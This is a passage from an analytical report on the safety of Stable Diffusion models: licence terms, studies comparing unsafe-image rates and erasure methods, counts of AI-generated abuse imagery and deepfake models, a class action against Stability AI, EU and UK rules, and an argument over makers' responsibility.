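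Anyone who redistributes the weights must give their users a copy of that licence, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*. The licence restricts uses such as crime, harassment and the exploitation of minors, but not sexual pictures of adults as such. The Community License, which came with the later versions, is free for organisations with less than $1 million in annual revenue. Larger organisations need a separate agreement.

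Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since 31 July 2025, goes further than the old licence. It bans bypassing the safeguards in the company's products and sexually explicit content, including anything "relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence". It applies to people who run the weights on their own machines under the company's research, Community or Enterprise licences. It doesn't mention the OpenRAIL licences, so it is unclear whether its bans bind someone who downloaded version 2.1 before the policy took effect.

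The policy's main penalty is to suspend or end a user's access, which matters to customers of the company's online service but hardly affects people who run a copy on their own computers. The company could still sue them for breach of the licence if it found out. The policy also doesn't mention plain nudity, such as in a life drawing, which most detectors in this field would count as unsafe.

### Two versions and several restrictions in one test

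Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, compared versions 1.4 and 2.1 and several restrictions on the I2P prompts. They did this to test their own method, SafePatch, which leaves the model's weights alone. SafePatch copies the half of the U-Net that narrows the grid and trains the copy to correct the noise prediction:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)+S(z_t,t,c,s)$$

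Here $S$ is the trained copy and $s$ is an instruction such as "Add clothes to the person". Some training examples pair an unsafe prompt with a safe picture that matches the rest of the prompt. Others are harmless, so the copy learns to add nothing when nothing needs correcting.

The table shows the share of pictures that either of two detectors, Q16 and NudeNet, flagged as unsafe. The middle column is an unweighted average of the paper's rates for the six categories other than sexual content.

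| Model or restriction | Sexual prompts | Other six categories | All of I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4 | 23% | 27% | 27% |
| Version 1.4 with the safety checker | 8% | 23% | 21% |
| Version 2.1 | 15% | 26% | 24% |
| Version 1.4 edited with ESD | 10% | 21% | 20% |
| Version 1.4 with Safe Latent Diffusion | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Version 1.4 with SafePatch | 5% | 8% | 7% |

Version 2.1 produced about a third fewer unsafe pictures than 1.4 on sexual prompts, but almost as many on prompts in the other categories. This is good evidence that the data filter partly worked. Version 2.1 also had a new text encoder, but if the drop had come from the encoder making the model worse at following these prompts, the other categories should have improved about as much. Safe Latent Diffusion is the only older restriction in the table that did well in every category, presumably because its list of unwanted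 content includes violence, self-harm and the other categories tested.

The ranking depends on the prompts used. Meng and colleagues also tested short prompts that named a country and tended to produce nudity, and 200 explicitly sexual prompts. Across both sets, ESD removed 93% of the nudity that version 1.4 produced and Safe Latent Diffusion removed 49%, although the two had tied on I2P's sexual prompts. The checker had done better than version 2.1 on the I2P prompts, but on the explicitly sexual prompts it removed 54% of the nudity and version 2.1 removed 72%.

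SafePatch's own 7% probably makes it look more effective than it is. Its training prompts came from Lexica, the site that also supplied I2P, so the test resembled the training more closely than it did for the older methods. The paper also gives a single I2P rate for Safe Latent Diffusion, although it measures the method's image quality at four strengths and the choice of strength greatly affects the rate.

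In a second test, with a separately trained SafePatch for each model, the rate fell from 14.8% to 1.5% for version 2.1 and from 12.4% to 0.8% for XL. The starting rate for 2.1 is well below the 24% in the table but very close to the 15% for sexual prompts, so perhaps the second test used only those. If it did, XL was slightly less likely than 2.1 to generate sexual content.

### Versions 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0

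Han and Lee ran versions 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0 without restrictions, as a baseline for their learned steering. On 647 I2P prompts, 41%, 42% and 44% of the pictures were unsafe, respectively. Despite its strict filter, version 2.0 did no better than the unfiltered version 1.5.

But only 100 of the prompts were from the sexual category. Suppose the filter cut the rate on those by a third, as in Meng and colleagues' comparison, from 41% to 27%. The overall rate would then fall by

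$$\frac{100}{647}\times 14\approx 2\ \text{percentage points}$$

With one picture per prompt, chance alone could produce a difference of about five points between two models. Han and Lee's figures also vary, since another table in their paper lists unrestricted version 1.5 at 44%. The results suggest that later releases brought no large improvement across I2P as a whole, but given this variation, they don't show that the filter failed or that version 3.0 is less safe than the others.

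I2P should, if anything, favour newer models, because its prompts come from a search for unsafe pictures that people had made with early versions of Stable Diffusion. These prompts will tend to produce more unsafe pictures on those versions than on a different model, even if both are equally prone to unsafe content in general.

### Version 3.5 against other open models

In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (March 2025), Ying, Zheng and colleagues compared version 3.5 Large with Janus-Pro-7B, an image generator from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used 671 I2P prompts and a model that reads both pictures and text to judge the results. On average, 39.9% of the pictures from 3.5 were unsafe, against 43.7% for Janus-Pro. The gap was much wider on sexual prompts, at 47% for 3.5 and 74% for Janus-Pro. Version 3.5 did slightly worse than Janus-Pro on hate, harassment,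 self-harm and shocking images.

Leng and colleagues compared 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version with five multimodal language models, which handle text and pictures in one network. They used 1,184 prompts from several collections, made ten pictures per prompt and switched off all external filters. In their main results, both versions had lower unsafe rates than all five multimodal models on every collection. On the longest and most detailed prompts, the rates were 28% for Large, 20% for Turbo, and between 30% and 61% for the others.

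Versions 3.5 Large and Turbo seemed safe partly because they often failed to draw anything sensible. Leng and colleagues tested 50 harmful prompts with complicated wording, taken from posts on the message board 4chan. They found that 80% of the pictures from 3.5 Large and 66% of those from Turbo were damaged, showing garbled shapes or just the words of the prompt. No rival model had more than 5% damaged pictures. The detector classified nearly all the damaged pictures as safe.

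The harmless versions of the prompts failed about as often, at 75.5% for Large and 66.5% for Turbo. A filter on sexual or violent training images can't easily explain that, so the models' main problem was understanding the prompt. Translating the long prompts into Chinese had a similar effect. Both versions of 3.5 scored zero, producing pictures that were damaged or unrelated to the request, while several rivals still produced unsafe ones.

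A rough correction is to count only the undamaged pictures. If $u$ is the unsafe rate and $d$ the share of damaged pictures, the unsafe share of the rest is about

$$\frac{u}{1-d}$$

With Leng and colleagues' second detector, the unsafe rates on all 500 of the 4chan prompts were 1.2% for 3.5 Large, 7.6% for Turbo and 14.1% for Janus Pro. The correction raises Large to 6% and Turbo to 22%, but leaves Janus Pro at 14% because Janus Pro produced no damaged pictures. The correction is probably too large, since the 50 prompts were unusually complicated. Still, differences in how well the models follow prompts could account for much of the gap, and could even mean that Turbo's rate is higher than Janus Pro's.

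The second detector's uncorrected results also weaken the main ranking. On the long prompts, it put 3.5 Large at 38% and Janus, the older version of Janus Pro, at 31%. Leng and colleagues say the two detectors show the same trend, which is true of most of the comparisons but not this one.

No study here isolates the effect of architecture, because version 3 replaced the U-Net, added a text encoder and used different training data all at once. To separate these changes, researchers would have to train the old and new designs on the same filtered images, then test both with unsafe prompts and harmless prompts of matching difficulty.

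### The same model, different rates

Papers often report very different rates for the same unmodified model:

| Version | Study | Prompts | Judge | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Schramowski and colleagues | All of I2P | Q16 and NudeNet | 39% |
| 1.4 | Meng and colleagues | All of I2P | Q16 and NudeNet | 27% |
| 1.4 | Meng and colleagues | I2P, sexual | Q16 and NudeNet | 23% |
| 1.4 | Yousaf and colleagues | I2P, sexual | NudeNet | 34% |
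| 3.5 Large | Ying and colleagues | 671 from I2P | Vision-language model | 40% |
| 3.5 Large | Leng and colleagues | 220 from I2P | A classifier called Unsafe Diffusion | 11% |

(The fourth row comes from Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a study of how safety edits damage ordinary pictures.)

Whether Stable Diffusion 3.5 appears more or less safe than version 2.1 depends on which study of 3.5 is used. Meng and colleagues found a rate of unsafe images of 24% for version 2.1. For 3.5, Ying and colleagues found 40% and Leng and colleagues found 11%. One would have expected Leng and colleagues' rate to be the higher of the two, because they used 220 prompts whose pictures an earlier study had already flagged as unsafe.

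Even studies that use the same detectors can count unsafe images differently. Meng and colleagues counted nudity only when NudeNet detected certain exposed body parts with a score above 0.7, and a lower threshold would flag more pictures. Studies also define "unsafe" differently. Leng and colleagues include political content, which isn't one of I2P's seven categories.

Some detectors are also inaccurate. Leng and colleagues had two people label 400 pictures and compared their labels with those of three detectors. OpenAI's moderation service, the study's main detector, agreed with the human labels 89% of the time, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier 74%, and Stable Diffusion's own safety checker 59%. With errors this large, a difference of a few points between papers means very little.

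### Erasure on newer designs

Most erasure research still uses version 1.4, more than four years after its release. Meng and colleagues call it the standard base model and chose it to compare their results directly with earlier work. Yousaf and colleagues used it for their main experiments in July 2026 to make a fair comparison, and Shi and colleagues used it in their November 2026 audit of erased models.

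This makes methods easier to compare, but some of the damage they do may not show up on an old model. Yousaf and colleagues measured that damage with TIFA, a benchmark that uses detailed questions to check each picture, such as whether it shows the right number of vases in the right colours. Version 1.4 scored 76.3 without an edit, 74.8 with RECE, 69.9 with STEREO and 62.6 with MACE. FID, the usual measure of image quality, can miss this kind of damage. With DES, which edits the text encoder, FID improved from 17.2 to 16.2 while the TIFA score fell to 71.6.

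In another test, unedited version 1.4 drew the right number of objects only 37% of the time, and when asked for two objects, it drew both 35% of the time. Yousaf and colleagues left out tests of placing objects and matching colours to them because the model almost always failed these even before editing, so any damage from an edit would have been hard to see. If newer versions are better at these tasks, similar edits might damage those abilities in ways that tests on 1.4 could not reveal.

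Yousaf and colleagues trace much of the damage to the text encoder. Safety training pushes the embeddings of different prompts closer together, so the U-Net has less to tell them apart by. They measure how spread out the embeddings $z_i$ of $B$ prompts are around their average $\bar z$:

$$S=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

DES reduced this spread to 80% of its original value. Another method, AdvUnlearn, reduced it to 72% and had a lower TIFA score, 63.1. Yousaf and colleagues' own method adds a penalty when the spread shrinks and another when similar prompts lose their relation to one another. It kept the TIFA score at 75.4 and cut unsafe pictures on I2P's sexual prompts from 34.3% to 1.2%. But it edits only the text encoder. Version 1.4 has one text encoder and version 3.5 has three, so editing one in 3.5 could leave the concept reachable through the other two.

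Steering has carried over to version 3 more easily than editing the weights. In Han and Lee's tests on version 3.0, the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 44% to 24%. SAFREE, which adjusts the prompt's embeddings without training, reduced it to 23%, as did Han and Lee's own method. Han and Lee could not test UCE or RECE, which edit the weights, because the official code for both doesn't apply to version 3.0.

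That is a limit of the existing code and formulas and doesn't prove that version 3 resists editing. Researchers have adapted ESD to flow-matching models, and Deng and colleagues worked with edited copies of version 3. There is much less evidence about what such edits leave in the model. Lu and colleagues' probes, Rusanovsky and colleagues' search for starting noise and most of the fine-tuning experiments used version 1.4. Shi and colleagues' small trial on FLUX.1-schnell was inconclusive.

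## Misuse of the open models and the duties of their makers

Misuse of the released models is hard to study because people run them on their own computers and nobody keeps a record. The evidence comes from pictures that turn up online and fine-tuned models that people share.

### Counts of abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to get them removed. In October 2026, it announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512.

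Videos had risen much faster the year before. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The combined total of images and videos rose by only 14%, to 8,029, which implies that still images fell from roughly 7,000 to about 4,600. The 40% rise in 2026 therefore follows a drop, although 6,310 images in six months is still well above the 2024 rate.

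These figures count what analysts found and confirmed, so they depend on how much the analysts search and where. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, AI-generated images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025. IWF analysts used to recognise many of them by an overly polished look, but that no longer works reliably, so some probably pass as photographs. The published totals don't show which model made an image, so nobody can work out Stable Diffusion's share from them.

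Reports from children themselves have also risen. In the first half of 2026, children made 420 reports of sexual images they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

### Downloadable deepfake models

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched two large sites for sharing fine-tuned image generators and counted the models built to depict a real, identifiable person. On one site, uploaders had labelled 34,439 models as depicting celebrities, and users had downloaded these almost 15 million times since November 2022. Four fifths were LoRAs, small files that adjust a base model. At least one person labelled a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 followers on social media.

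The researchers then took 15,349 models from both sites, leaving out rarely used ones, and labelled them by hand:

| Base model | Models examined | Depict an identifiable person | Name advertises sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| A rival open family, released in August 2024 | 4,358 | 29% | 4.8% |

Of the 2,083 models that depicted an identifiable person, 96% depicted women. None of the descriptions that the researchers examined mentioned the person's consent.

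For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, so they had to judge each model's purpose from its name, description and tags. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models as "sexy" but fewer than 1% with openly sexual terms. Most of the models may have other uses, or uploaders may avoid words that break a site's rules. Download counts are a poor guide to harm, because one person may never use the file while another makes thousands of pictures with it. The study did not cover anything that people exchange privately.

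One user had posted 975 of the celebrity models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted just one. This concentration gives the sites some leverage. The site with most of the deepfake models prohibits models designed for photorealistic pictures of minors, and the researchers found none there, so hosts can apparently enforce a rule when they choose to.

### Under-age figures in response to adult prompts

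People may also get illegal pictures without wanting them. *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, a paper from the 2026 WACV computer vision conference, describes a test of six image generators with prompts that specified adults. Age-estimation programs classified some of the people in every model's pictures as underage, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had one of the two highest shares.

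Such programs make mistakes, particularly with people close to 18, and an ordinary portrait of someone who looks 16 is not illegal. The study therefore measures a risk, not how often users receive illegal images.

### The class action against Stability AI

In March 2026, three young women and girls from Tennessee sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They alleged that someone had used its technology to turn real pictures of them as minors into sexual images. In an amended complaint in July, two more plaintiffs joined the claims against the company, now called SpaceXAI, and the original three added Stability AI as a defendant.

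Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) quotes the new allegation that an app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the plaintiffs, says Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain abuse images. It also says the company dropped a later version's stronger restrictions because they were unpopular, and that "nudify" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into nudes, then spread.

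The complaint's allegations go further than the public evidence:

| Allegation | What is known | What the plaintiffs still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI knew that the training data contained abuse images | Thiel reported such images in LAION-5B in December 2023 | That the company knew when it released the early versions in 2022 |
| It gave up version 2.0's safeguards to win users back | It loosened the data filter for version 2.1, saying the strict one had removed too many people | That popularity was the motive, and that later versions lacked adequate safeguards |
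| Apps built on its models produced the plaintiffs' images | Researchers have linked Stable Diffusion to such apps in general | Which model produced these particular images |

The last point may be difficult to prove. The original *Class Action Complaint* (2026) blamed only xAI for the images of the three Tennessee plaintiffs and alleged that xAI licensed its technology to outside apps. Both accounts could be true, because an app can use more than one company's model, but the plaintiffs will need to show what each model contributed.

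The suit relies on federal laws against child abuse images and trafficking, and on state law. The plaintiffs want damages and an order requiring better safeguards. They propose a class of everyone in the United States who had real pictures of themselves as a minor turned into sexual content with an app built on Stability AI's models.

Stability AI told NPR that it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that safety was not a top priority. It said it had "implemented robust safeguards" and worked with civil society groups and other companies to strengthen them. There seems to have been no ruling yet on the claims against it.

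### European and British rules

An EU ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It also covers AI-generated child abuse images. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act through an amendment that took effect in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

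The AI Act treats a model as a component of an AI system, not as a system. The ban therefore applies most directly to whoever offers or runs an app, and it is less clear how far it applies to a company that only publishes weights. An open-source licence alone would not exempt a company from the ban, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices. According to the IWF, criminal law does not prohibit AI-generated abuse images in every member state, and a proposed directive would close that gap.

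British law already treats realistic AI-generated child abuse images like photographs. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, extended the law to the tools by making it an offence to make, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce child abuse images. Under that wording, a model fine-tuned for the purpose is illegal, but a general model that someone could misuse presumably isn't. The IWF says British measures also target guidance for offenders and ban nudification tools.

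A successful test of a model for this ability creates an illegal picture, so Creţu and colleagues used images of children wearing glasses as a substitute. The British government has announced plans to let designated bodies test models directly. The IWF welcomed this, but pointed out that the law doesn't require companies to test a model before releasing it or to share their results.

### The argument that makers are responsible

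Some critics hold the maker of an open model responsible for anything that people can still get it to draw. Their reasoning can be set out in six steps:

1. The maker chose the training data, trained the model and published the weights.
2. People can get those weights to draw prohibited pictures.
3. The maker could foresee before the release that some people would do so.
4. The maker could have prevented it at a reasonable cost.
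5. Anyone who releases a product is responsible for harmful uses that they could have foreseen and prevented at a reasonable cost.
6. So the maker is responsible for whatever people can get the weights to draw.

The premises cover only uses that the maker could have foreseen and prevented, but the conclusion extends to "whatever people can get the weights to draw". The first premise is also complicated for version 1, because Stability AI was only one of the three organisations behind it.

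### Foreseeability

The third premise is the strongest. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, describe a notable rise in AI nudification tools from 2017 onwards. They also note that OpenAI filtered sexual content from DALL-E 2's training data before releasing the model in April 2022, four months before Stable Diffusion's release. The safety checker is even better evidence, because its three special-care concepts all described children, so its developers had evidently considered sexual pictures of children before the public release.

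They could not have foreseen everything. According to Kamachee and colleagues, early misuse focused on celebrities, and software that could add a private person from a few photographs appeared a month after the release. That excuse was no longer available when version 3.5 came out in October 2024. By then, reports to the main American clearing house for child exploitation that involved generative AI were rising from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. (These include other kinds of exploitation as well as abuse images.)

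Foreseeability is central to the complaint against xAI. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* quotes a passage in which the plaintiffs argue that a model able to draw sexually explicit images would "foreseeably be used to generate CSAM" without safeguards in the model itself. This seems right as a prediction about the public as a whole, but it doesn't establish that a particular safeguard would have prevented the plaintiffs' images.

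### What users add

Further training can teach a model something it never contained, as it did with version 1.4 and the Pokémon Sprigatito. If the second premise includes pictures that a model can draw only after such training, every maker of an open image generator is responsible for almost every possible picture. A maker who filtered the data perfectly would be as responsible as one who didn't filter at all, which would remove much of the reason to be careful.

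Most of the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues found are add-on files that their creators trained on photographs of a particular person to reproduce that person's likeness. The base model supplied the rest, including what bodies look like and how to make a picture realistic. An obscure person's face usually comes entirely from the creator's photographs, but the ability to draw nudity may come from either the add-on or the base model.

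A maker can still be at fault when a user deliberately misuses its model. Someone who leaves out a precaution against a particular kind of misuse has a poor defence in saying that another person committed it. The user who makes a picture bears the most blame, but the developer of a nudify app and the site that hosts a model of a real woman can share responsibility for it because of their own choices. Kamachee and colleagues argue that sites which don't remove models designed for such images foreseeably amplify the harm.

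The under-age figures in the WACV study are a different case, because the prompts specified adults and nobody had retrained the models to draw anyone younger. If a user gets an illegal picture this way, the maker can't blame the user's intentions or added training.

### What a maker could prevent

American courts sometimes decide whether someone should have taken a precaution by comparing its cost with the harm it would avoid. A version for a model's safeguards is

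$$B<(P_0-P_1)\,L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the safeguard, $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the chances of harm without and with it, and $L$ is the size of the loss. A safeguard doesn't have to be perfect to pass this test. It only has to reduce the expected harm by more than it costs.

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse an unrestricted model, of whom 900 would only type prompts and 100 would be willing to retrain it. If a data filter would stop 600 of the people who only type prompts and none of those willing to retrain the model, a maker who omits the filter is responsible for 600 preventable cases. Under the argument's broad conclusion, that maker would be responsible for all 1,000 cases, and a maker who used the filter would be responsible for the remaining 400.

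Kamachee and colleagues defend something close to the narrower version, arguing that developers "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm" when they train a capable video model without effective filtering, add too few safeguards afterwards and release the weights. They accept that no defence is perfect but say that making misuse harder still reduces harm.

It is uncertain how much friction helps. In the glasses experiment, an imperfect filter raised the number of attempts needed only to about ten. The 600 in the example may also be too high, because one person who retrains a model can put it into an app for thousands of people who couldn't retrain one themselves. Users can also switch to another model. Michigan Public cites research that found version 2 was much less popular than the Stability AI models before and after it.

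$B$, on the other side of the formula, includes the damage a strict filter may do to pictures of people. Stability AI's complaint that its filter removed too many people is therefore relevant, but it would more easily justify a better detector or a somewhat looser threshold than no filter.

The original complaint lists several safeguards as industry standard, including filters on prompts and finished images. People who download the weights can leave those filters out, so an open model's maker has to rely mainly on filtering the training data, editing the weights and testing before release. The maker's critics can therefore fairly expect more of these measures.

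### The benefits of open release

Open weights let people generate pictures privately, adapt a model to their own work and avoid depending on a company's rules. They also let outsiders examine the model. Rando and colleagues could work out what the safety checker missed only because they had its code, and nearly all research on concept erasure depends on downloadable weights.

Most shared models seem to have ordinary purposes. About 10% of the models in Hawkins and colleagues' sample depicted an identifiable person, advertised sexual content, or both, including 127 Stable Diffusion models that did both. The true share may be higher, since the labels came from the models' names and descriptions.

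These benefits are a good argument against forbidding open release, but a weaker one against requiring developers to take care before release. People can still run a filtered model privately, and researchers can still study it. The benefits also go mostly to people who use the models, while much of the harm falls on people who never agreed to take part, such as a schoolgirl whose picture someone has altered, and the benefits to users don't compensate them.

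### No recall

The maker of an open model that turns out to have a fault can stop distributing it and warn people, but can't recall every copy the way a carmaker recalls cars. Other copies of version 1.5 remained after Runway removed it. It would be unreasonable to blame a maker for failing to control copies it can't reach.

That limit makes the duty before release stricter. A company that hosts its model can correct a mistake within days, which mostly ends the harm. With published weights, the same mistake can cause harm for as long as anyone uses them, which raises $L$ and justifies spending more on testing and filtering. A maker that knows it can't correct a serious fault later has a strong reason to delay the release until it has looked for one.

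If people can already make a certain picture with version 1, publishing another model with the same ability may do little further harm. But this can excuse only the later maker, and only if the new model doesn't make the pictures more realistic or easier to produce. Version 1 probably made the larger difference because it was the first widely available model of its kind, but the makers of later versions had much better evidence of how people would misuse such models.
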